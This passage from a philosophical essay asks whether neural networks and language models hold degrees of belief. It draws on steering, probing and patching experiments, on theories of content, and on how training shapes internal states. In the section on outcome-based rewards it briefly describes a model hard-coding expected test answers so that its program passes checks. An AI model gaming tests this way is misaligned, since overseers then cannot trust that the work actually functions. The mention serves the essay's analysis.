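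This links good forecasts to a good posterior, but the evidence is indirect, because removing an attention head removes more than the posterior. The posterior at each position can also affect only the next forecast, because attention in a one-layer transformer reads only the embedded symbols, not the finished posteriors at earlier positions. Changing the posterior after the tenth symbol would change the forecast of the eleventh but no later forecast. Someone who becomes more confident that the source is in A starts from that confidence when the next symbol arrives, whereas this network starts again from the symbols.

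X did intervene. He sorted each network's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and then replaced the activations at one position with those from another sequence. In the easy version, replacements from the same cluster changed the output by 0.009 on average (again in Kullback–Leibler divergence), and replacements from a different cluster changed it by 0.236. The figures were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium version, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard one.

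In another test, X replaced the activations with the average of a cluster and compared the output with the forecast of someone certain of the matching state. In the easy version, the right cluster cut the error from 0.785 to 0.323, and a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters gave almost the same error, 0.0223 and 0.0228. X warns that an average may fall where few real activations lie. Swapping activations between sequences reduces this problem.

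These interventions changed the output, but probably came too late in the network to test much else. X labels the site resid_post_1, which by the usual convention of numbering layers from zero is the output of the second of two layers, so only the final output step follows. Activations copied there already encode a forecast, so those with similar posteriors would be expected to change the forecast less, as they did. A cluster average also could not have produced the forecast that follows from certainty about the hidden state. Even an ideal observer of the easy source identifies that state correctly only 56% of the time, so each average blends many uncertain posteriors.

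An experiment by Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, comes much closer to changing a credence. They trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols, a parent and its two children. Every symbol is either plus or minus, and each child matches the parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the group uses. The symbols appear in random order, so the network often sees a child before the parent.

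Suppose the matching probability is 0.9 and the network has seen one plus child. The parent is then plus with probability 0.90, and the other child is plus with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Both forecasts depend on the same hidden fact. In general, if p is the matching probability and P is the probability that the parent is plus,

probability that the other child is plus = p × P + (1 − p) × (1 − P)

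Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the activations, just after attention, that pointed towards plus or minus according to the evidence. They pushed the activations along it by various amounts and recorded both forecasts. A push that raised the parent's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 should have raised the other child's from 0.82 to 0.86. The two forecasts moved together as the equation requires across the range they tested, most closely where the matching probability was highest.

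The matching shift in the other child's forecast is good evidence that the state combines with other information as a credence should, because a vector that merely favoured the symbol for a plus parent would not be expected to shift that forecast by the right amount. The evidence is not conclusive, because training had already coordinated the two forecasts at the few values that the direction naturally takes. The most informative results are therefore for values in between, which correspond to states that no input produces.

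The experiment also shows why a state that the network uses may not look like a probability. The value along the direction is about the same after two plus children as after one, because attention averages the symbols. The second child should raise the parent's probability from 0.90 to 0.99, and most of that increase comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations by an amount that depends on how many symbols the network has processed. A probe restricted to this direction would therefore recover which value the evidence favours, but not how strongly. A functionalist can treat the direction and the scale together as the state that functions as a credence.

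For one alphabet in each network, training never included a prediction of the parent after both children. The networks still gave two agreeing children more weight than one, but the increase was too small. A juror who undervalues a second independent witness can still have a credence, so this error is compatible with the networks having one. It is less clear what the credence would be about, because the parent is also a symbol that the network has to predict, and Mohammadpour and Franke accept that the data cannot reveal its exact causal role.

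### Number sequences and personas

An early and influential example of this kind of intervention on language models is *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how the models represent true and false statements. Adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour is now called steering, and the vector is often the difference between the average activations for two sets of inputs.

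Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, show how such a vector can fail. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the curve. The activations for bell curves with averages from 300 to 700 lay along an arc, so a straight line between two points on the arc passes through a region where the model's activations do not normally fall.

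They then tried to move the model from an average of 300 to an average of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Going halfway along the straight line towards 700 gave the right average but far too large a standard deviation. Following the bend kept the standard deviation close to 100. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 was similarly limited, working on nearby averages but failing on distant ones. A set of probes, however, could tell the averages apart at every layer, with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.99.

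Whether the straight line went wrong depends on which credence it was meant to produce. Someone sure that the average is 500 should forecast a narrow curve, while someone torn equally between 300 and 700 should forecast two peaks, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. So a wide forecast at the halfway point is not obviously a mistake. To tell which state the model was in, one could show it a few more numbers near 700 and see whether it ruled out 300 at once or moved its estimate gradually.

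Sarfati and colleagues made their main comparison at the last layer, so it shows that they could produce a chosen forecast with some precision, but it is much weaker evidence about what else the model does with its estimate. They also found that the model does not behave like an ideal observer who assumes that the source never changes. In one test, the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. After another 300 numbers, such an observer would still have expected about 392, but the model had already moved to the new average, and the spread of its forecast had widened and narrowed again. An observer who thought that sources sometimes change would do much the same.

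Steering may have more in common with a changed prior than with new evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various things, such as that it will do whatever it takes to get what it wants. They put up to 128 example answers from a particular persona, a psychopath for instance, into the prompt, and steered the model towards or away from that persona at the same time. They found that a simple formula described the results:

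log odds of answering as the persona would = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants the experimenters fitted to the data. Each additional example contributes less evidence than the one before, while steering adds a fixed amount whatever the prompt contains. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98.

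If the log odds start at −3, a probability of 5%, and steering adds 2, the probability rises to 27%. If examples have already raised the log odds to −1, the same steering raises the probability from 27% to 73%. A changed prior would have the same pattern of effects. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so the vector wasn't simply pushing the model to say yes.

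But a bias towards answering like a psychopath would also add a fixed amount to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model's probability of giving the persona's answer equals its belief in the persona, so their results don't show whether the belief changed or only the inclination to give that answer. They found similar results, with the same ambiguity, in a task without personas, where the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers, broke down at high strengths, and had no clear effect on some models. The formula describes the change in output well, but treating that as a change in belief is an interpretation.

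### Confidence and the decision to answer

A credence should affect what a system does as well as what it predicts. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the decision to answer a question or abstain, which should depend on confidence. They gave four language models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They measured confidence as the probability that a model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.

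They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find the answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations outsiders can access. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. One would expect such a drop in someone who had become overconfident and started to answer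 questions they should have skipped.

However, the way they built the vector makes this result hard to interpret. They compared two sets of questions. In one, the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and in the other the gap was small. They balanced the sets so that the vector would not favour any particular answer, but by construction it favours answering over abstaining. Abstention would have fallen in the same way if the vector had only made Gemma less willing to abstain, without changing how likely it took its answer to be right.

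A further analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, and 26.2% to a change in how the model acts on its confidence. This does not remove the difficulty, because the "confidence in abstaining" is the probability of the fifth option, and Gemma abstained whenever that option had the highest probability. Almost anything that changed the decision would therefore have appeared as a shift in confidence.

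Their last experiment is better evidence of a credence, though it involved no steering. They told each model to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's decisions depended about equally on this threshold and on its confidence from the first round, so with the same confidence it answered under one instruction and abstained under another. A credence combines with a variable goal in this way to determine a decision. The fit was loose, since when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma largely ignored the thresholds until the experimenters tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and kept the one that worked best.

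Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream and to single attention heads.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguished truth from falsehood well |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
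| Uniformity | Training on varied data gave truth directions that held across subjects |

The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, including what they call minimal functionalism. Minimal functionalism is weaker than Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, which requires the model to use the direction in a way appropriate to belief. A reliable change in behaviour shows only that the model uses the direction, since a desire, a persona or a habit of agreeing could also change behaviour reliably. The uniformity result may also be partly due to the probes, because varied data helps a probe find whatever the subjects have in common.

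### Somebody else's belief

A network may use a belief that it attributes to someone else. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B and two other models simple stories about two characters. In such a story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

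Prakash and colleagues traced how the model finds the answer. It labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and stores the labels for Carla and the cup alongside the word "coffee". The model then matches the labels for the question with the stored ones, which identifies the second drink as the answer, and retrieves the word from that drink's place in the story.

They tested this by copying activations from a different story, in which the character in the question comes first and the drink is tea. When they copied the activations at the last word of the prompt from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was not the right answer in either story. This makes sense only if the copied activations represented "the first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the original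 story. The result was consistent across 80 cases.

In another intervention, Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations for a sentence saying that one character cannot observe the other with activations for a sentence saying that she can. The model's answer about her changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. By the standards of the experiments on probability, this is an excellent demonstration that the model uses the state, because the state depends on the evidence and changing it changes the answer in a specific and sensible way.

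But the belief in question is Carla's. If the model has a belief of its own here, it is that Carla believes the bottle contains beer. Whatever a character believes in these stories is true, so it is easy to confuse a state that represents Carla's belief with one that represents what is in the bottle. The two differ when a character is mistaken. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A model that understands the story needs one state for where Sally thinks the marble is and another for where it is, and intervening on either would change some of its answers.

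The same holds for degrees of belief. A model could be sure that the marble is in the box and 95% sure that Sally is 60% confident that it is in the basket. A probe that returned 0.60 would have found a probability that the model uses to predict what Sally will do, and it would be a mistake to report it as the model's own credence about the marble.

An experimenter can test whether a decoded probability is the network's own or one it attributes to a character by changing the state and asking more than one question. If the 0.60 is the probability the network attributes to Sally, raising it should change where the network predicts she will look, but not where it would send someone who wanted the marble. The result would be harder to interpret for a chatbot, because the network may treat the assistant it is playing as one more character. Measuring the assistant's confidence would be enough for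 someone who thinks the character is the believer, but someone who thinks the network is the believer would also need to find out whether that confidence guides the network when it plays other characters.

### What a decisive test would look like

The best test would change a candidate credence once and check whether the results match several predictions that no simpler effect could satisfy together. The small transformer can illustrate this, using the marker described earlier, which indicates whether the network scores points for naming the more likely or the less likely next symbol. After a single 1, the posterior for A is 0.68 and the chance that a 1 comes next is 0.64. After a single 0, these values are 0.28 and 0.44.

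An experimenter could compute the difference between these two states at a middle layer and apply that vector after a single 1, under each marker. If the vector lowers a credence, it should reverse the network's choice under both markers, whereas a vector that only pushed the output towards 0 would reverse the choice under just one.

| Points for naming | Choice before the change | Choice after, if a credence has fallen | Choice after, if the output has only been pushed towards 0 |
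|---|---|---|---|
| The more likely symbol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The less likely symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.28 lies within the network's normal range, since real sequences produce it. Smaller changes should have proportionately smaller effects on any probabilities the network reports, and random vectors of the same size should not produce this pattern. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the result comes from the method.

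For a language model, the test could use the coding agent described earlier, which has traced a fault to one file and can take a minute to check this before making an edit that might waste ten. An intervention that raised its credence from 0.80 to 0.95 should make it skip the check and edit at once. But if a wrong edit would waste 100 minutes, the expected waste would be five minutes, and the agent should still check. A vector that merely made the agent less inclined to check would make it edit at once in both cases. If the intervention did raise its credence, the agent should also report a higher probability for that file, and lower ones for the others, when asked.

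The experimenter should also run the reverse test, holding the state at 0.80 while the agent reads an error log that clearly points to the file. If the agent's confidence depends on that state, the agent should keep testing as if it had not read the log. If it edits the file immediately, the evidence affected the decision by another route, and the state is at most part of the agent's credence.

Finally, the agent's user might have said that she thinks the fault is in a different file. Raising the agent's own credence should then change which file it edits and what it tells her about the fault, but not what it says she believes.

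## What did training select a network's states to track?

Suppose experiments established that a network uses its 0.68 as people use a credence. A functionalist would not need to know how training produced that state, because its present causes and effects settle its role. An interpretationist need not know either. Dennett asks whether ascribing beliefs predicts behaviour, and Lewis's interpreter may use the training record as evidence without requiring beliefs to have any particular history. J. Robert G. Williams needs part of the answer, because his account starts from the functions of perceptual states and intentions. Millikan and Shea need all of it, because on their theories what a state is about depends on how the state, or the mechanism that produces it, came to be there, and for most networks that history is training.

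### Gradient descent as selection

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, even though it involves no population of competing variants. This version of gradient descent estimates each adjustment from a random sample of the training data. The network adapts, and its weights are the features that vary. One objection is that the gradient biases the variation by steering each change towards a lower loss, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help. The paper replies that counting biased search as cumulative selection does little harm.

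A mathematical result supports this reply. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network whose weights undergo small random mutations. The procedure accepts or rejects each mutation with a probability that depends on how it changes the loss. For very small mutations, the procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and averaging over many runs removes the noise. If mutating a network and keeping the helpful changes selects weights for lowering the loss, it would be odd to deny that gradient descent does too, since it follows the mutation procedure's average path. The mutation procedure tries out real variants, whereas gradient descent only calculates what a small change would do, but in both cases the weights have their final values because of their effects on the loss.

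Selection can also favour some parts of a network over others. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) describes how gradient steps strengthen the paths from features that help predict the target, and how those features can then become components of more complex ones. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes much the same process in networks with more weights than they need, where gradient descent amplifies weight patterns that reduce error.

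Training can select a state for the information it carries only if that information affects the loss, which limits what we can claim a state is for. When no later layer uses a state, its gradient is zero. A state may also carry information that training did not select it to carry. In X's experiment, probes decoded the posterior about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones, so decoding it after training is no evidence that training put it there.

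### What the log loss rewards

If the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.64 and the network gives it probability q, the average pre-training loss, or log loss, is

L(q) = −0.64 ln q − 0.36 ln(1 − q)

Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the average log loss is 0.653 for a prediction of 0.64, 0.896 for 0.9, and 1.664 for 0.99. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's log odds is q − 0.64, where q is the predicted probability. Gradient descent therefore pushes an output of 0.9 down and an output of 0.5 up, and on average leaves 0.64 unchanged. If training had scored only how often the network's favoured symbol came next, outputs of 0.64 and 0.9 would have received the same score. The log loss thus gives a historical reason for output probabilities to be accurate in degree.

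Hidden states do not appear in the loss formula, so training favors accurate probabilities for them only as a means to good forecasts. If the small transformer's posterior for A were 0.78 when it should be 0.68, its forecast of another 1 would be 0.69 instead of 0.64, and the average loss would rise by about 0.006 nats. That small increase would be the only pressure on training to correct the posterior. A network that reached 0.64 by tallying recent symbols would do equally well without a posterior. Hidden-state probabilities can still have the function of improving forecasts, as the heart's pumping has the function of keeping an animal alive, but only if the network in fact relied on them.

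Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves how much a model loses by ignoring a difference in the world. Each possible state of the world gives its own probabilities for the next token in each context. If a model treats several of these states alike, then

lowest possible loss = unavoidable loss + average divergence among the merged states' predictions

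The divergence is zero only if the merged states give the same next-token probabilities in practically every training context. Suppose text comes equally often from two sources, one of which produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. A model that cannot distinguish the sources minimises its average loss, at 0.69 nats, by always giving 1 a probability of 0.55. A model that can distinguish them can reduce the average loss to 0.56 nats, a difference of 0.13. If the sources differed only in the colour of the machine producing the symbols, ignoring the difference would not increase the loss.

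Dalla Riva confirmed the equation on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *The Communist Manifesto*, using languages as the states of the world. As the range of prediction tasks grew, the number of groups of languages a perfect predictor had to distinguish rose from one to five.

The theorem explains why predicting text can require sensitivity to the world. But it describes the best possible predictor and does not show that gradient descent will find it. Dalla Riva also defines a representation in terms of the states of the world that the model's predictions distinguish, not in terms of activations. And because a difference in the world affects the loss only if it shows up in text, the theorem does not settle whether the model's states are about the world or about the text.

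### The case for text

Suppose that 80% of the sentences in the training data that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 20% say Sydney, and that the context doesn't indicate which kind of writer produced the text. The best prediction gives Sydney a probability of 0.2, for an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 would be closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss would be 0.93 nats, so pre-training would push its probability for Sydney back towards 0.2. That probability is exactly right as an estimate of what people write but far too high as a credence that Sydney is the capital.

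*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to training as a whole, including fine-tuning. It concludes that if a model has implicit beliefs, they are about correlations between tokens in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that a model trained only on text has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

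In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend this problem to networks that compute with vectors, asking how those vectors could refer to anything in the world without people to interpret them.

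### The case for the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they learned of it from others who had the right contact with it. Text likewise carries information about the world its writers live in.

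Function is harder to establish. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They think pre-training can establish ultimate functions in narrow domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model that infers the situation can predict text with fewer resources than one that memorises sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT. When experimenters changed its internal record of a square from holding an opponent's piece to holding one of its own, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

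This is strong evidence that the network uses the record, but weaker evidence of what the record represents, because in Othello the list of moves determines the position. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves stress that a game has a fixed set of objects and strict rules, which most text lacks.

But the Australian example can also support their view. Real contexts contain clues about the writer, so a model will predict better if it can tell a geography textbook from a confused tourist's diary, and better still if it keeps a state for the correct answer separate from its estimate of what each writer knows. Training would then reward the state for the correct answer because it improves prediction. A defender of the text answer can reply that this state tracks what well-informed writers write. If well-informed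 writers are always right, both descriptions fit the training loss equally well.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about preference fine-tuning, in which people compare pairs of responses and training makes the preferred ones more likely. In their simplified example, judges choose whichever response contains more truth and less falsehood. Training then strengthens internal states that help the model produce true answers, so success depends on how the world is. Those states would keep their function despite occasional mistakes.

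Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure that isn't what makes these models impressive, could determine whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is a separate matter, since simple organisms can have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive output without any. They also accept the awkward consequence that two models with identical weights could differ in content. If a model underwent only pre-training but by luck ended up with exactly the weights of a fully fine-tuned one, its states would lack any content that the other model's states owe to fine-tuning, though no test of the two models could reveal a difference.

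### Human beliefs as the target

People who judge a model's outputs can reward truth only as far as they can recognise it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that states in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in the training text and in annotations of the model's outputs. The paper argues that this is compatible with models being competent, because a system can understand things, and so have a competence relevant to the world, without states directed at the world.

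Shea's test is to find which stronger correlation would most improve performance, and it favours the ICML paper's view of fine-tuning. Suppose judges are right about 95% of the questions and approve an answer whenever it matches their own opinion. A model that always told the truth would win approval 95% of the time, while one that always matched the judges' beliefs would win it every time. When the judges are wrong, training therefore rewards the answer they believe. Judges who checked a reliable source before deciding would be wrong less often, but the reward would still depend on what they concluded.

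A supporter of Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the judges' beliefs are mostly true for a reason, and that this reason is part of what explains the model's success. The truth explains the judges' opinions, and those opinions explain the reward. The dispute resembles the one between Millikan and Neander about the frog. Even if everyone agrees on the history, whether the network's state represents the truth or the judges' opinions depends on the theory of content.

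Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that teleosemantics is the wrong theory for language models. The theory became credible through its application to animals such as frogs, which go hungry when their detectors respond to shadows instead of flies. A language model is judged by standards of good language, and its selection history is connected to the world through human raters. Cojocariu holds that organisms achieve grounding through experience before they have words. A cat can track a mouse without language, and a child has usually met cats before she learns the word for them.

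The fact that content is borrowed seems too weak an objection by itself. A pupil may learn about quarks entirely from a teacher who marks her answers, and her beliefs are still about quarks. But she already has many beliefs she acquired by looking at and handling things, and a language model trained only on text has no beliefs acquired that way. Cojocariu's argument therefore succeeds against such a model if borrowed content requires some content of one's own, but not if a reliable chain of transmission is enough.

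Preference fine-tuning also gives less support than pre-training does to reading a network's states as degrees of belief. Suppose judges approve of the answer "1" 64% of the time and "0" the rest of the time. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions gets approval 54% of the time, while one that always answers "1" gets it 64% of the time. The reward therefore favours certainty in the output, although fine-tuning usually keeps a model fairly close to its earlier behaviour. A graded internal state could survive as a means of choosing the better answer, but this reward does not require the output to express its degree.

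### Meaningful words without contentful states

Grindrod separates the meaning of a model's words from the content of its internal states. A theory of mental content has to explain how a state comes to be about something when no meaning was there before, whereas a theory of linguistic content can assume an existing language. Grindrod applies two theories of linguistic content, Gareth Evans's account of how names work in a community and Millikan's account of words, and concludes that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if nothing inside it has mental content.

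If Grindrod is right, a chatbot that prints "there is a 68% chance of rain" has produced a meaningful sentence about rain. It would not follow that the chatbot has a credence of 0.68, or any credence at all. One could then check its stated probabilities against the weather without treating them as reports of its confidence.

The AI researcher Abram Demski offers a broader version of teleosemantics, on which a symbol means whatever something optimised it to reflect accurately. On this view, a map is about its territory, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the territory, even though each carries information about the other. The view applies easily to a language model's output probabilities, which pre-training adjusts to fit the text, but less easily to internal states. Training makes the small transformer's posterior more accurate only where that improves its forecasts,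 so on Demski's version the posterior is about the hidden state only if accuracy about that state was a subgoal of training and not a by-product.

### Functions from use

These answers all base functions on training, but people often use models for purposes other than those they were trained for. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Iwan Williams, who also wrote about structural correspondences, proposes deriving functions from what people intend a system to do. A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A component that helps the system do that thing also has a deployment function, which is whatever it contributes.

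On Williams's account, a component can have a function even if nobody knows the component exists. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on this account the minerals' function was to form those structures. Similarly, an activation pattern in a chatbot could have the function of carrying information about rivers because it helps the chatbot answer geography questions, whatever the training objective was.

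Williams sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI. It should be normative, so that a component can fail to do what it is supposed to do. It should allow misrepresentation, in which a component fails to carry the information it has the function of carrying. And it should be relevant to the explanations researchers want, usually of how a model performs the task people now use it for. Functions from training meet the first two requirements, but Williams argues that only deployment functions meet all three.

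Suppose engineers train the two-state transformer to predict a vibration sensor's signals so they can compress the recordings. State A happens to be a worn bearing and state B a sound one. A maintenance team later uses the network to stop the machine whenever the forecast probability of another 1 rises above 0.6. One day a loose mounting produces the same signals as a worn bearing would. The forecasts remain accurate, but the team stops the machine unnecessarily.

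The network's states have misrepresented a sound bearing as worn if their function is to detect worn bearings, but none of them has gone wrong if their function is to predict signals. The deployment account explains the failure the team cares about, so it satisfies Williams's third requirement here. It satisfies the other two because the team's purpose sets a standard that the states failed to meet.

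But the engineers may still be using their own copy of the network to compress recordings. The two copies would then differ in content despite having the same weights and processing the same signals. If the maintenance team stopped using its alarm, the content of its copy would immediately change. A tool's function can change with its use, as when a stone used as a doorstop becomes a paperweight, but this fits credences badly. An accountant's confidence in her figures does not become confidence about something else just because a new employer uses her reports for another purpose. Deployment functions may therefore be right for explaining how a model serves its users but wrong for deciding what it believes.

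Using a network also cannot give it a distinction it lacks. Dalla Riva shows that if a model with fixed weights responds identically to two states of the world under every prompt, no choice of prompt will separate them. No component of such a model helps tell the two states apart, so none can have the deployment function of doing so.

### Rewards that depend on outcomes

Some newer training depends less on human opinion. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem and an automatic check determines the reward, for example by running a program's tests or a proof checker. Training then strengthens whatever led to success. A proof checker accepts a valid proof even if every mathematician expected the theorem to be false, so training strengthens the states that helped to find the proof regardless of what people believed.

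The reward still depends directly on the check, not on the property the check is meant to test. If a program passes its tests because the model hard-coded the expected answers, the reward is the same as if the model had fixed the program. Shea's test would then favour states that track whether the tests will pass, rather than whether the program works. The gap between passing the check and being correct is widest when the tests are poor, and it almost disappears for formal proofs, which pass the check almost exactly when they are valid.

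Robots provide the closest parallel to the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a robotic body does not by itself give a model states about the world, because the model also needs the right learning history. In a later post on their paper, they point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. At least some of the internal states in these systems persist because they help to choose actions that produce particular outcomes in the world. People still decide what counts as success, but a state that helps a robot grasp a cup has been useful because of where the cup was, and its usefulness need not depend on a rater's opinion.

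Outcome-based training can also favour degrees of confidence if the tasks require them. The coding agent described earlier can spend one minute on a test to avoid a mistake that wastes ten. It should edit at once when its credence that it has found the right file is above 0.9, and test otherwise. If those times were the same in every task, training would need to produce only a state that distinguished credences above 0.9 from those below. If the times varied widely, a finely graded state would earn more reward. That state would also have to guide action in combination with different stakes, which the small transformer's posterior never had to do.

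### Evidence that could separate the answers

The answers make different predictions only where text, opinion and fact differ. Suppose most web pages give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, a guidebook that all the raters trust gives 1932, and the council's records correctly give 1933.

| Training signal | Answer that scores best | What a state that helps would track |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token of web pages | Mostly 1931, with some probability for other dates | What people write |
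| Ratings by people who trust the guidebook | 1932 | What the raters believe |
| An automatic check against the council's records | 1933 | The date, or what the records say |

Experimenters could create many such disagreements and save copies of the network throughout training. In each copy, they could look for separate states that track the common answer, the raters' answer and the true answer, make each state more accurate in turn, and measure the effect on the loss or reward used at that stage. This would apply Shea's test to the network's actual history. If fine-tuning on ratings strengthened only the state that tracked the guidebook, that would support the ICML paper's answer. If it also strengthened a state that tracked the true date on topics where the raters were mistaken, that would support Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer.

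For degrees of belief, a more revealing experiment would add a thousand copies of one web page to the training data, clearly marked as copies. The copies make the page's claim more common in text but provide no new evidence for it. A state should rise with the number of copies if it tracks what people write, but should stay almost unchanged if training selected it to track the strength of the evidence, even as the network becomes more likely to print the claim when it continues a web page.

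## Do the measured numbers behave as one set of degrees of belief?

Even if training gave a language model a state that tracks the strength of the evidence, different ways of measuring its confidence in a proposition might give different numbers. Suppose researchers want its credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, an example from Keeling and Street. They can ask how confident it is, and it may answer "75%". They can ask 100 times who directed the film and count how often it names Fincher. They can ask whether the statement is true or false and look up the output probability of "True". Or they can fit a probe that estimates a probability from the model's activations. If the model has a single credence, these numbers should agree, or differ in ways we can explain.

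### Temperature, sampling and tokens

Stated confidence depends partly on chance, because the program that runs the model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw. The same question may get "75%" on one run and "90%" on the next. Keeling and Street conclude that even if the model has a credence, it is a matter of luck whether a single report matches it. Researchers can ask many times and see where the reports cluster, but they are then relying on frequencies, which depend on settings that the user chooses.

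One of these settings is the temperature, T, which enters the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T)

Here x_k is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, with logits of 2 and 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
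| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The network computes the same logits in all three cases, so its confidence cannot have changed. Another setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. At a temperature of 1 and a p of 0.7, the probability of "Yes" alone exceeds the threshold, so the model always outputs "Yes".

Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, which developers typically use in training, and a p of 1, which excludes no tokens. With these settings, the frequency of a one-token answer approaches its output probability as the number of trials grows, so agreement between the two measures doesn't independently support either. Keeling and Street also say that nobody has explained why a credence should show up as a frequency, since someone who wants to be right would give the most likely answer every time.

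Output probabilities are also hard to treat as credences because they belong to tokens, whereas credences belong to propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, so their probabilities must be added. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens such as "Basingstoke", so one might divide the total for affirmative answers by the total for affirmative and negative ones. Keeling and Street reject this ratio too, because words such as "probably" and "unlikely" also express an attitude to the proposition. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. Rewording the question from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" also changes the probabilities.

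### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend almost the same formula as a definition of a model's credence. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

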